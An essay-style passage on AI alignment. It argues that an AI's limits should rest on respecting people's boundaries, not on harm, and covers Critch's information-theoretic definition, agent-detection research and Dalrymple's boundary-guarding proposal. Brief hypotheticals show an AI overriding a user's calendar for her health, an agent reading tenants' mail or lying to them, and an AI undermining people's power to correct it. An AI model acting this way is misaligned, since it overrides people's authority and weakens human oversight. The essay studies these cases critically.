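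Mill held that people are not harmed merely because they think someone else's conduct "foolish, perverse, or wrong", so in such cases there is no harm to weigh. The Victorian Web interprets harm in Mill as mainly the breach of rules that any society needs to survive, such as those against violence, those about property and those that make promises binding. But many different sets of property rules could meet that need, so someone who does badly under the present set might claim that the rules themselves harm her. Mill seems to have accepted claims of this sort.

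Many writers on the harm principle have used the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition of harm as a wrongful setback to a person's interests. A setback is wrongful when the act that causes it violates the person's rights. A candidate who loses a fair competition suffers a setback, but nobody has violated his rights, so his loss is not a harm under Feinberg's definition, and there is no need to weigh it against social benefits.

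It also changes the answer about the fast, because Feinberg accepted the old legal maxim that a person who consents suffers no wrong. If the woman understands the risks and asks for the plan anyway, the assistant doesn't wrong her by writing it, and the fast is not a harm in this sense even if it goes badly. The two translations therefore conflict most sharply when designers use "harm" in its everyday sense.

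A person can be offended without being harmed, because disgust or embarrassment is unpleasant but need not set back any of her interests. For example, an AI that helps a user write a blasphemous joke for a friend may offend a believer who hears about it later, without harming him. Mill still allowed society to restrict some indecent acts in public, and Glod stresses that the public setting justifies the restriction.

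The word "wrongful" makes Feinberg's definition depend on an account of people's rights. Feinberg acknowledged this, calling the harm principle a "mere empty receptacle" until someone supplies its normative content (quoted in Tahzib, *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*). The philosopher Joseph Raz went further, arguing that one can harm a person by denying her what she is due, even if she ends up no worse off than before. Raz also thought that governments owe their citizens a good range of valuable options, so on his view a government harms citizens when it fails to provide those options.

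Tahzib shows that the same form of argument can support very different policies. A government that owes people protection from their own weakness of will can defend compulsory seatbelts as preventing harm. A medieval theocrat could say that he owed people salvation and defend the inquisition in the same way. Tahzib thinks some limit is necessary, for instance that the underlying moral theory be minimally plausible. But he concludes that the harm principle explains almost nothing about what rights people have.

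A designer who trains an AI to avoid harm faces the same problem. If the AI comes to believe that it owes the fasting woman good health, it can describe changing her calendar as preventing a harm. An instruction only to avoid harm does not rule this out. The designer would have to add that she has the authority to decide what she eats, which already describes a boundary.

### The nap in someone else's house

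A person can also cross someone's boundary without harming them. The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagined a man who enters your house while you are out, without damaging the lock, and naps in your bed. He brings his own sheets, leaves everything clean and goes before you return, and you never find out. You are no worse off by any ordinary measure, but he has wronged you because you have the right to decide who uses your house.

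Ripstein concluded that liberals should give up the harm principle and base the limits of state power on each person's sovereignty over herself and what is hers. Defenders of the harm principle often rely on sovereignty too when they explain what counts as harm. *Sovereignty and Consent* (2023) describes the resulting objection that sovereignty alone can justify those limits, which makes harm superfluous.

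The nap could count as a harm under Feinberg's definition because it sets back the owner's interest in controlling who enters. But that setback would just be the violation of the owner's right, so asking whether the nap is harmful would add nothing to asking whose house it is.

The minimal standard needs to be based on boundary crossing rather than harm. It then forbids the nap, which does the owner no harm, and permits winning a fair competition, which may harm the losers a great deal. This difference matters especially for AI systems because they can enter many private places without disturbing anything. For example, the landlord's agent could read a tenant's letters and reseal them.

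## Defining a boundary by the flow of information

An AI that must not cross people's boundaries needs to know where they are. Laws set out who may open a letter or enter a flat, but they differ from country to country. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, wanted a boundary to be more than "an arbitrary constraint or social norm". He had in mind a layer that separates a living thing from its surroundings and that outsiders could recognise without asking for its opinion.

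In October 2022, Critch defined boundaries mathematically in terms of information. Roughly, a living system has a boundary if its inside and the outside world influence each other only through the layer between them. The system must also make decisions that keep this arrangement going.

### Inside, outside and the layer between

Critch divides the complete state of the world at each moment into four parts:

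- **V**, the viscera, is the inside of the system.
- **A**, the active boundary, is the part of the layer that mainly the inside controls. It corresponds to the system's actions.
- **P**, the passive boundary, is the part of the layer that mainly the environment controls. It corresponds to the system's perceptions.
- **E**, the environment, is everything else.

For a tenant at her kitchen table, V includes her heart, her memories and her plans. Her speech and the movements of her hands belong to A, and the states of her eyes, ears and skin belong to P. The landlord's agent is in E. The four parts cover the whole world without overlapping, so no influence can come from outside them.

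Time moves in steps, and each part can influence others at the next step. When the kitchen light comes on (E), the tenant's eyes respond (P), and then she knows it is on (V). When she decides to leave (V), she stands up (A), and the chair scrapes the floor (E). With a perfect boundary, E cannot directly influence V or A at the next step, and V cannot directly influence E or P.

Critch calls the layer an "approximate directed Markov blanket". A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside and outside of a system statistically independent. The blanket is directed because it has separate channels for action and perception, and approximate because real bodies leak. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a plain-language account of Critch's definition, gives the example of viruses, which affect people in ways they cannot control. It adds that people try to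 reduce such leaks and would gladly improve their immunity if they could do so easily.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston had already described living things in terms of Markov blankets. In the comments on Critch's first essay, Jan Kulveit complained that it overlooked this work, and Critch replied that he was describing a gap in economics and game theory. Friston's theory treats an organism as minimising surprise, whereas Critch thinks organisms survive because they tend to keep themselves working as decision-makers.

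### Infiltration and exfiltration

Critch measures leaks in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. An event with probability *p* has an uncertainty of

*h(p)* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which is 1 when *p* is one half and 0 when the event is certain or impossible. The mutual information between two things is the number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. It can also be conditional, which means that the observer already knows some third thing.

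Infiltration is information that gets into the system without passing through P. For one time step it is

Mut((V, A) at *t*+1 ; E at *t* | V, A, P at *t*).

Suppose an observer knows everything about the tenant at time *t*, including what her senses are registering. If learning about the rest of the world would still help the observer predict her next thoughts or movements, something outside her is affecting her by a route other than her senses.

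Exfiltration, which amounts to a loss of privacy, is information that gets out without passing through A:

Mut((P, E) at *t*+1 ; V at *t* | A, P, E at *t*).

Here the observer knows the whole outside world and everything the tenant is doing. If learning her thoughts would still help predict what happens outside her, thoughts she has not expressed are affecting the world, as they would if a machine could read her mind.

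Critch measures a whole history by taking the average, discounted average or maximum over its steps. The choice matters for rare intrusions. If one step in a million has one bit of infiltration and the rest have none, the average is a millionth of a bit, but the maximum is one bit.

As a toy example of how the measure behaves, suppose a person's whole inside is a single bit, 1 if she wants to stay in her flat and 0 if she wants to leave. She is equally likely to want either. The environment is also a single bit, set at each step by a new toss of a fair coin. Her senses and actions carry no information. At each step, the environment's bit directly overwrites hers with probability *q*. Otherwise hers stays the same.

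1. An observer sees that her bit is 0. It will become 1 only if the environment overwrites it and the coin shows 1, which has probability *q*/2. The observer's uncertainty is *h*(*q*/2).
2. The observer then looks at the coin. Half the time it matches her bit, so nothing can change and no uncertainty is left. The other half of the time it differs, and her bit flips with probability *q*. The average uncertainty is now *h*(*q*)/2.
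3. Infiltration is the difference, *h*(*q*/2) − *h*(*q*)/2.

By symmetry, the result is the same if her bit starts at 1.

| Chance *q* that the environment overwrites her bit | Infiltration per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits |
| 0.01 | about 0.005 bits |
| 0.2 | about 0.11 bits |
| 0.5 | about 0.31 bits |
| 1 | 1 bit |

Exfiltration is zero throughout, because her bit has no effect on the next coin toss.

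### Bits do not measure how bad a crossing is

Suppose something in the environment will kill a person with probability 0.001. Whether she lives or dies is a yes-or-no event with an uncertainty of *h*(0.001), or about 0.011 bits. Mutual information with an event cannot exceed the event's uncertainty, so this risk adds at most about 0.011 bits of infiltration.

Suppose the bit in the toy example records which of two tunes is running through her head. An environment that overwrites it one time in five scores about 0.11 bits, nearly ten times as much as the one-in-a-thousand risk of death. An AI limited to 0.05 bits per step could take that risk of killing her but could not change the tune that often.

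Another part of Critch's definition applies more directly to death. He describes the system by a decision rule, which takes V, A and P at one step and gives probabilities for V and A at the next. The rule does not use E, so it can describe the system perfectly only if there is no infiltration. Its description error is the gap between its predictions and what the system tends to do. A rule that fits a living tenant will have a large description error after she dies.

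But description error measures surprise, and Critch stresses that a low error does not mean the system makes good decisions. One of his suggested measures, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, becomes infinite if something happens that the rule treated as impossible, whether it is a harmless twitch or a death.

The number of bits also doesn't depend on consent. A surgeon who removes an appendix changes the patient's inside as directly as an attacker with a knife does. A commenter on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, a survey of writing on the subject, gave surgery as an example of ethical intrusion. The reply was that a patient who has consented is not in conflict with the surgeon.

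Critch allows for this through the decision rule. In his example, two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, open their membranes to exchange DNA. Material crosses both boundaries, but Critch sees no violation, because Bailey's own decision rule kept working and led it to open its membrane. The surgical case is harder, since a patient under general anaesthetic is not deciding anything. To count her earlier agreement, the definition would need to specify how long a decision stays in force and what it covers.

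Some serious wrongs produce no infiltration. When the landlord's agent lies to a tenant about when her lease ends, the false date reaches her through her eyes, which are part of P. Once an observer knows what she has read, also knowing the state of the agent's computer may not help predict what she will think next. A comment on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* makes the general point that closing the side channels does little good if an attacker can take control of someone through the ordinary channel.

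Measuring information flow also doesn't show who has authority over what. A squatter who locks himself into an empty flat may be as sealed off from the street as a tenant with a lease, and the flat's walls can count as a boundary under Critch's measures in both cases.

### What Critch wanted the definition for

In *«Boundaries» Sequence*, his introduction to the series, Critch said he would start with a gap in game theory, then turn to gaps in AI alignment and finally to existential risk. He listed eight alignment problems that he thought a better notion of boundaries would help with, and in December 2022 he published a sketch of how it could help.

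Boxing an AI means confining it so that it can affect the world only through approved channels. Critch advises defining the box by the flow of information. A limit on information can be tested without first working out whether the AI shares people's preference that it stay inside. Some researchers had argued that a well-aligned AI would need no box, since that preference would be enough to keep it there.

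Corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, involves two boundaries. The AI has to open its own boundary so that people can change it, and it must not cross the boundary around their ability to decide whether to correct it. In a passage quoted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, Critch says the AI must not tamper with a person's perceptions, actions or thoughts in a way that reduces this ability.

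Critch also wanted AIs to pursue their goals only by means that fall within an agreed scope, which he calls scoped consequentialism. He compares a well-behaved AI to an electrician, who may change things in your home, but only through electrical repairs that you have agreed to. The electrician may not sneak in to unplug the heater, even if that would prevent a fault. He also may not hack your thermostat to send emails from your account, which is electrical work in a sense but not the job you gave him.

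In all of these cases, Critch treats boundaries as more basic than preferences. Observers can in principle check a boundary by counting bits, but they usually have to infer preferences from behaviour, though a program's source code might state its preferences openly. Counting the bits is also very hard, because V and E are complete states of a person and of the world around her, which nobody can record. Any practical test would have to use a simplified description, which might leave out a leak. David Dalrymple nevertheless hoped to use the idea as a safety condition that a machine could check an AI's plans against.

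### Would different agents come to respect boundaries?

Critch's argument for boundaries in game theory starts with bargaining. Game theorists describe a player's preferences with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, but the scale has no natural zero. Standard theories of bargaining therefore need a disagreement point, what each player gets if talks fail.

Suppose two neighbours can earn £100 from a job they do together, or £20 each if they work alone. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal (the disagreement point). If both neighbours value money in proportion to the amount, they get £50 each. If one can wreck the other's workshop when talks fail, leaving the victim with no earnings from working alone, the same formula gives the bully £60 and the victim £40.

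Critch points out that the disagreement point is fixed only if something protects it from what happens during the talks. For many people that protection is their home, where they can go and mind their own business. A boundary might be physically strong, or a social convention might protect it. If neither is the case, Critch asks whether the players would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before they knew which position they would be in.

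Critch also conjectured that very different agents could converge on the norm of respecting boundaries. Mutual information and causation mean much the same to everyone, while most preferences are specific to whoever holds them. Boundaries could therefore be a Schelling point, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. He labelled this speculation but suspected there was a theorem to find.

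In *Acausal Normalcy*, Critch (2023) extends the idea to civilisations that can never communicate but can reason about what the others would accept. He suggests that they would probably share norms about respecting boundaries. He defines respect by consent, so aliens, for example, should get our consent in some form before visiting Earth.

Wei Dai, a commenter on the essay, asked why these civilisations would settle on norms at all, when each might instead write down its ultimate values as a utility function and merge it with everyone else's. Critch replied that a merger also requires decisions about boundaries, because the parties would have to choose a formula for combining their values and guard against anyone who had exaggerated their preferences to get more out of the deal. So a merger needs some rules, but those rules might protect only those strong enough to demand them. Wei Dai also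 suspected that many of the participants could be AIs that other civilisations had created by accident, which would make their norms even harder to guess.

Later writing on boundaries links the conjecture to repeated games, using the example of poker. In angle shooting, a player deceives the others to get information out of them, for example by appearing to call a bet without putting in the full amount. If a table tolerates this, honest players can move to another one. Over time, the honest tables are better places to play, much as groups of cooperators can do better than groups of cheats in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

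People can stop dealing with a cheat only if they have someone else to deal with, and they can punish him only if they have some power over him. The risk of being abandoned or punished gives roughly equal players a reason to respect one another. An AI much more capable than the people around it might have no such reason, since they might be unable to avoid or punish it. Critch strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey these norms. His conjecture may still help people choose a rule to build into an AI, because a norm that many kinds of agents can understand may be easier to agree on.

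### The choice of histories

To compute infiltration, one must first assume a probability distribution over histories of the world, and the choice of distribution can change the result a great deal. In the toy example with *q* = 1, the environment overwrites the person's bit at every step and so controls her completely.

| How the environment's bit behaves | Infiltration per step |
|---|---|
| It is 1 half the time, at random | 1 bit |
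| It is 1 one time in a hundred, at random | about 0.08 bits |
| It is always 1 | 0 bits |
| It always matches her bit | 0 bits |

In the last two rows, an observer who knows her bit learns nothing new from the environment's bit, so the measure is zero even though the environment has full control. Likewise, if something in the environment kills her in every history the distribution allows, her death adds nothing to the measured infiltration.

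A positive infiltration result is more trustworthy than a zero. The four parts contain the whole state of the world, so no hidden cause can produce a false link between E and the person's next state, and positive infiltration means that E has directly influenced V or A. Zero infiltration may only mean that the boundary was never tested in the assumed histories.

The problem also affects attempts to find boundaries by computer. Lenia is a simulated world in which stable patterns called gliders move across a grid. A glider seems to have a boundary because it holds together when other things hit it. But if the assumed histories contain only one glider in an empty world, many arbitrary divisions of the simulation will also show little infiltration or exfiltration, because so little is happening. Including histories in which bullets hit the glider rules out most of these accidental boundaries,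 but someone must then decide how many bullets to include and where they come from.

One proposed remedy is to measure the effects of interventions. Judea Pearl's theory of causation distinguishes between seeing that a variable has some value and setting it to that value. In the toy example, an experimenter could set the environment's bit to 0 and then to 1, leaving everything else alone. The probability that the person's bit ends up as 1 would change by exactly *q*, however the environment's bit normally behaves. When *q* = 1, the experimenter would find that the environment has complete control in all four rows of the table.

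Interventions can also expose systems that only seem to act for a purpose. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly may look as if it is trying to block the pipe, but if someone widens the pipe, the rock does not adapt.

The remedy requires someone to decide which interventions count. Some must be excluded, since no living thing would keep its boundary if the experimenter replaced the air with molten lead. Supporters of the approach want the tests to reflect stable mechanisms, such as a gun that fires at random or a scarce supply of food. But they must still decide which variables to put in the causal model, and that choice already determines much of how the model divides the world. There may also be no single measure of both causal influence and information flow, in which case a boundary would need a separate score for each.

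Testing for a boundary is easy and harmless in a simulation, but it may not be with a person. If an AI tried to overwrite a tenant's thoughts to see whether it could, it would cross the boundary it was trying to find. It would have to rely instead on a causal model learned in other ways, which could be wrong about her. The causal score also wouldn't measure how bad an influence is, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing her would score lower than a one-in-five chance of changing the tune in her head.

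### The clock and the division into parts

Critch's definition also assumes that the whole world moves forward in steps on a single clock. He acknowledged that this ignores relativity, but thought boundaries would remain a useful concept. The length of a step also affects what counts as infiltration. Suppose a tenant has an unopened letter in front of her, and a step lasts one minute. Her eyes hold no trace of the letter's contents at the start of the step, but by the end she has read it. The contents therefore help predict her next state even if the observer knows everything her senses registered at the start, so ordinary reading counts as infiltration.

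Very short steps can have the opposite effect. If a step lasts a millionth of a second, a needle spends many steps in the tenant's skin before it reaches anything deeper. If the skin belongs to P, anyone who knows the skin's exact state can predict that the needle will go deeper, so a forced injection may produce almost no infiltration. Critch did not specify the length of a step and doubted that it was crucial.

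Scott Garrabrant, who researches the foundations of agency and greatly admired Critch's definition, has a more general worry about time. In *Boundaries vs Frames*, Garrabrant (2022) avoids models that place an agent inside a time that already exists. He thinks time and the independence of inside from outside are basically the same concept, so a theory of boundaries shouldn't take time for granted. He expects a discovery that changed how researchers think about one to change how they think about the other. He offers no replacement, and accepts that a simple notion of time is better than having nothing to say about boundaries.

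Garrabrant also doubts that the world comes already divided into objects that one can draw a line around. Drawing such a line works fairly well for a person or a country, because each occupies a region of space, but less well for an algorithm that runs on many computers or an idea that spreads from person to person. He would rather divide up the possible states of the world than the objects in it. Critch replied that he too wanted his definition to cover social boundaries, which often don't follow the physical separation of objects, and Garrabrant agreed. Another difficulty is how a blanket could follow a person who walks across a room.

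Even for a person sitting still, the line between A and P can be hard to draw. When two people shake hands, each of them partly controls how both hands move. Critch suggested measuring how much control the inside and the environment each have over every feature of the boundary, using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. A feature would belong to A if the inside had more control over it, and to P if the environment did. Garrabrant replied that some features would seem to belong to both or to neither.

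Garrabrant's own mathematical framework, finite factored sets, does not assume a fixed clock. But when he wrote, it could not express the direction in which information flows, which Critch's definition needs to distinguish a person's senses from her actions.

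## Finding boundaries and deciding whose count

An AI that respects people's boundaries has to detect boundaries and know which ones deserve protection. Researchers have made some progress on detection, mostly in small simulated worlds. But because tumours have boundaries too, even a perfect detector would not settle which boundaries to protect.

### Detecting an agent by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. One way to find an agent, then, is to change the consequences of its actions and see whether it adapts. A rock that happens to fit a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would behave the same way whatever the effects.

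Their method needs a list of variables and the results of experiments on them. The experimenter must also be able to change each variable's "mechanism", which sets how the variable depends on its causes. The output is a diagram that labels each variable as a decision, a goal or a chance event, and shows which decisions and goals belong to the same agent.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it meant to with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1.

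1. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it goes left, the probability is 0.3, so it goes right.
2. The experimenter puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. It now goes left, so its choice depends on where the cheese is.
3. The experimenter arranges things so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a way to the cheese.

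The algorithm therefore labels the direction as a decision and the cheese as the goal. Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm gives the right diagram under five assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally. They test it on worked examples rather than on data. The algorithm finds two agents in a learning system where one component acts on another's advice, and none in a simple chain of causes.

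The method fails when a human and a robot share the same goal, because it then reports a single agent. This is a problem for the minimal standard because designers often want an assistant to share its user's goals, and the diagram would then show no boundary between them for the assistant to respect. The method also detects decisions rather than bodies, so a test run during an operation would probably miss the anaesthetised patient, who adapts to nothing.

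The result also depends on the modeller's choices. If the list leaves out the real goal, the algorithm labels that goal's causes as goals instead. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out that the algorithm finds an agent in an example like the mouse only when the diagram includes the mechanisms, although the diagrams with and without them describe essentially the same situation. The paper proposes a continuous score for goal-directedness instead of a yes-or-no answer.

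### Following something that moves

The statistical approach is to look for a Markov blanket, the layer that makes inside and outside independent. Abram Demski's *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023) presents Sam Eisenstat's argument that such a blanket cannot track anything whose path depends on what happens to it.

Suppose a model of the landlord's building has one variable for each spot at each minute. A tenant leaves her flat at noon and turns right to the lift, or left to the stairs if she hears that the lift has broken down. A blanket is a fixed set of variables, so it can't change with her route. If it surrounds the stairs at 12:01, it contains the tenant on some days and only air on others. If it surrounds both routes, it always contains some empty corridor.

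Demski rejected the idea that the modeller should wait and see which way the tenant goes, because whether a set of variables is a blanket depends on the probabilities before anyone knows the variables' values. If an observer already knows every value, no variable gives further information about any other, so any set would count as a blanket. The modeller could instead define a variable for "the tenant at 12:01, wherever she is", but only after finding the tenant by some other means.

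John Wentworth, another researcher on the foundations of agency, replied that this notion of a blanket was too narrow. The blanket can be any random variable that makes the two sides independent, even if it isn't a set of points in the original model. Demski took this to allow quantities such as the temperature of the tenant's skin, which has a value wherever she goes. Wentworth conceded that the simplest version of the theory still had no way to locate the agent.

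Demski at first marked the post as no longer endorsed, but later added a note with a narrower correction, saying that the argument had needlessly assumed a blanket must fit neatly onto a causal model. Dropping this assumption creates a problem for Critch's definition, which must distinguish what a person senses from what she does. That distinction depends on the direction of influence, and Demski doubted that one could recover it from variables with no clear relation to causes.

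### Labels that change over time

In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) built an algorithm that finds boundaries that can move. It uses measurements of a system's many small parts over time to label each part, at each moment, as environment, boundary or the inside of an object. The user sets the maximum number of objects it looks for. A part cannot pass from inside an object to the environment without first joining the boundary. The algorithm also produces simplified rules for how the objects behave.

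Beck and Ramstead tried it on four simulations, ran each at least ten times and kept the run with the best statistical score.

| Simulated system | What the algorithm found |
|---|---|
| Newton's cradle, five hanging balls that pass a swing from one end to the other | Most often, the moving balls were the object and the still ones the environment. The next most common answer made the still balls the boundary |
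| A burning fuse | The flame was an object that travelled along the fuse and disappeared when it went out |
| The Lorenz attractor, a point that moves chaotically between two loops | The point was "object" near one loop, "environment" near the other and "boundary" in between |
| Particles that gather into something like a cell | There were five objects: a disordered state, a simple and a complex membrane, and a loose and a tight nucleus |

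The fuse is the most encouraging result because critics had used flames as a counterexample to blankets. The cradle shows that the same data can support two sensible divisions. In the cell, the membrane counted as a different object once it had grown more complex, so an AI that protected these objects might treat ordinary growth as one object disappearing and another appearing.

The algorithm favors the simplest description of the whole system. This preference is necessary because every particle has a Markov blanket at every moment, so the definition alone excludes almost nothing. Beck and Ramstead say that good labels help with prediction and compression, but they don't claim that the labeled objects have metaphysical significance.

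Statistical methods also have difficulty separating agents that interact. Zarncke (2025), in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, grouped variables that carried information about one another, then tested whether each group had a blanket, allowing for a small leak. In simulations, agents that interacted or shared resources soon merged into one. A couple with a shared kitchen and bank account might merge for the same reason. Solar panels that all responded to the sun in the same way also came out as a single agent. Zarncke acknowledges that the algorithm cannot yet find agents in real-world data.

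### Boundaries in the model and in the world

Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that a Markov blanket is part of a model rather than part of the system being modeled. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which statisticians use to describe independence between variables in a model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be the real boundaries of living things. The usefulness of Pearl blankets in statistics does not show that Friston blankets exist.

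They argue that a modeller can find a blanket only after choosing what to call internal. In the knee-jerk reflex, for example, either a doctor's hammer or a command from the patient's brain can make the patient's spinal neurons fire. If the modeller treats the brain's command as internal, its blanket includes the spinal neurons, which it affects, and the hammer, which is another cause of their firing. The doctor's hammer is then part of the patient's boundary. Treating the spinal neurons as internal doesn't help, because anyone who kicks the patient's leg then becomes part of the blanket.

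The blanket also changes with the model's level of detail. A finer model would put the tendon and the muscle between the hammer and the neurons. Critch's definition excludes the hammer from the patient only if someone has already assigned the hammer to the environment.

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the warning but see a continuum, rather than a sharp split, between blankets that are merely useful and blankets that describe what exists. A safety rule may not need the second kind. If several reasonable models of a tenant all place her boundary near her skin, an AI can rely on that boundary without settling whether it is ultimately real. Models of a family would probably differ much more in where they place its boundary.

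A boundary that depends on a model also depends on what the modeller knows. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin and davidad, 2024), Chris Lakin suggests that other agents are sovereign from an observer's point of view only to the extent that the observer lacks information about their internal states. An AI that had a detailed scan of the tenant's brain and could simulate it might not need her boundary to predict her. If the rule protected only the boundaries in the AI's own model, people would lose protection as the AI learned more about them. Dalrymple tentatively suggests using boundaries to identify the humans, then treating them as players in a cooperative game however predictable they are.

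### Whose boundaries count

Many things besides people have boundaries, including rocks and states. Counting only agents rules out some of them, but it doesn't leave only people. Kenton and colleagues' example of an agent is a firm that would change its price if its customers became more price-sensitive. A newborn baby might do worse than the firm on their test for agency.

A tumour keeps itself going and stays distinct from the tissue around it. A surgeon may cut a patient's skin because the patient consents, but doesn't need the tumour's consent to remove it, because the tumour has no moral claim to survive. No measurement of information flow shows that the tumour lacks this claim.

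Dalrymple agrees with Lakin that the relevant boundaries are those of moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake. These are mainly humans and, to some degree, animals and plants, and possibly nations and institutions. He wants people to help create the AI's basic picture of the world, and thinks that identifying the entities with boundaries could be a layer of interpretation on top of it. People would then supply the moral judgment, which the mathematics does not provide.

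### Hard cases

One objection to the minimal standard is that it gives no guidance when nobody can say whose boundary is whose. In a comment on the dialogue between Lakin and Dalrymple, Miyazono asks when a foetus or baby gets its own boundary. A foetus has its own body, but almost everything that reaches it comes through its mother's body, so a statistical method for finding boundaries might find one system or two. If it finds two, one lies inside the other, and protecting the foetus may mean controlling what the woman does with her body. The minimal standard defines a boundary by authority, and a foetus exercises none, but nearly everyone would protect a newborn, which exercises none either.

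Miyazono also asks whether euthanasia always violates a boundary, if bodily boundaries depend on the continuation of life. A doctor who ends a dying man's life at his request stops the process that defines his boundary in biological terms. The minimal standard permits this because he consented, unless Locke was right that nobody can consent to being killed. The case is hard because people expect a boundary to protect both a person's life and his control over his body.

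With toxins, it is hard to say how much counts as crossing a boundary. Anyone who breathes out in a lift puts carbon dioxide into other people's lungs, and Miyazono could not think of a convincing general rule for how much of a substance one may feed someone. The dose can rise smoothly from trivial to fatal, with no physical step at which a crossing begins. Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, measures the independence of inside and outside on a scale from 0 to 1, but a rule that forbids acts would still need a cut-off. The obvious cut-off is the dose that starts to do harm, but using it would bring back the concept of harm, which the standard was meant to replace.

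A phone can hold part of someone's memory. Suppose a woman keeps her passwords and her grandchildren's birthdays on her employer's phone, and an AI agent wipes it on the day she retires. The agent has arguably crossed no boundary of hers if the phone is just company property, but it has done something closer to injuring her if the phone is part of her mind.

Philosophers have used Markov blankets on both sides of this debate. According to Bruineberg and colleagues, Andy Clark thinks the boundaries that blankets indicate can shift over time and that several can exist at once, while Jakob Hohwy uses blankets to argue that all thinking happens inside. Menary and Gillett (2022) argue that neither Pearl blankets nor Friston blankets can settle where the mind ends. The commentary *There is no “inference within a model”* also calls both the wrong sort of tool for the dispute.

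Animals are easy to detect, as the mouse example shows, but they cannot consent in the way the standard requires. A dog cannot agree to a vaccination, so if it had the same full protection as a person, a vet would not be allowed to treat it. A side constraint is all or nothing, so it is hard to use one to protect animals "to some degree". An AI would need a further rule, perhaps one that lets an owner consent for the animal within limits.

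With digital minds, it is unclear what to count. Zarncke expects agents based on large language models to be hard to find, because a model may run on several computers and depend on human operators. A thousand copies doing exactly the same thing would resemble the solar panels, so the algorithm would presumably report one agent. Kenton and colleagues' definition generally excludes a trained system that no longer learns, but includes the process that trained it. People also disagree about whether such systems have interests, so finding the boundary of a copy would not show whether deleting it wrongs anyone.

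### Natural boundaries, custom and law

Miyazono suggests that people must choose some boundaries, such as those of property and towns, which vary with culture and local law. But he guesses that boundaries found in nature may be enough for everything related to preserving life. An AI built to respect boundaries the law already protects would be easier to deploy.

That guess is plausible for ordinary killing. Stabbing a healthy adult without her consent invades her body on any sensible account, and an AI does not need a statute to recognise this. The guess is less plausible for Miyazono's own examples of the foetus, the dying man and the poisoned drink. These all concern the preservation of life, but knowing all the biology involved would not settle what anyone may do.

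The law can settle questions that biology can't, for example by setting a maximum dose or requiring the dying man to sign a form, and courts can apply it to new cases. But some laws have denied people protection, and an AI that took its boundaries only from statutes would have respected slavery when it was legal. A reasonable compromise is to let the law add to what an AI protects but never let it exclude a living person. This would still leave euthanasia unresolved, because both sides claim to be protecting the dying man.

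How much the unclear cases matter depends on how often an AI meets them. An AI agent working for a landlord can know that it may not open the tenants' mail without deciding whether a foetus has boundaries, and when it is in doubt it can usually ask or hold back. But an agent rewarded for results may meet unclear cases more often than a person would, because profitable acts that nobody has clearly forbidden are often borderline. Some jobs also leave no neutral option. An AI that controls the drug pumps in a maternity ward or a hospice has to act on some view of whose boundaries count.

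## An AI that guards boundaries and does nothing else

If an AI could identify people's boundaries, its designers could ask it to protect those boundaries from everyone else, which is a much bigger job than not crossing them itself. Dalrymple proposed this in 2022 as a way to get humanity through what he calls the acute risk period, roughly the years in which somebody might build a machine that kills everyone. He thought the AI could do this without learning most of what people value.

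### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

Writing as davidad in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* in December 2022, Dalrymple called one of his main assumptions the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. "Deontic" refers to duties and permissions. Informally, the hypothesis is that some property of how the world unfolds, which he labels Q, lies between two others:

everything people would endorse on reflection ⇒ Q ⇒ nobody kills everyone

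Each arrow means "guarantees". The first item is Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. Q requires much less than that but more than bare survival, since an AI could avoid killing everyone by sparing a single village.

The exact version scores each possible history of the world, over a limited period, on several features that people can understand. Each score is zero or negative. The hypothesis claims that humanity very probably survives if all the scores are close to zero, and that an AI could very probably keep them at zero with technology within the reach of science. A candidate for Q can fail on either count. A rule that nobody's breath may enter anyone else's lungs would stop many pandemics, but no AI could enforce it. An AI might be able to enforce a ban on nuclear weapons, but that would do nothing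 about pandemics.

Dalrymple was optimistic largely because of Critch's and Garrabrant's work on boundaries. In January 2023 he wrote that his favourite target for an AI was to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings", which he considered a far less ambitious goal than human values. *Safety first*, a plain-language account of the hypothesis, explains that safety only requires that actively harmful outcomes don't happen, which is hopefully easier to achieve than full alignment.

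He meant this as a stopgap. He would prefer AI systems that people could trust as virtuous moral agents, but he feared that someone would build a human-level AI before anyone knew how to make one trustworthy. He thought something like learning human values would still be necessary in the long run.

The first arrow is hard to satisfy because it means Q may not forbid anything people would endorse on reflection. Arresting a murderer, quarantining a traveller and operating on an unconscious accident victim all involve acting on someone's body without consent. If people would endorse some of these, then "no boundary crossings" cannot be Q unless it has exceptions. An AI that enforced it without exceptions might keep everyone alive, but it would sometimes stop people from doing things they had good reason to do.

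### Proving that a plan meets the specification

Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture was a design for an AI that could be trusted with this job. It separates three tasks that one large neural network might otherwise do together: learning about the world and about what people want, planning, and acting. In outline, it works like this:

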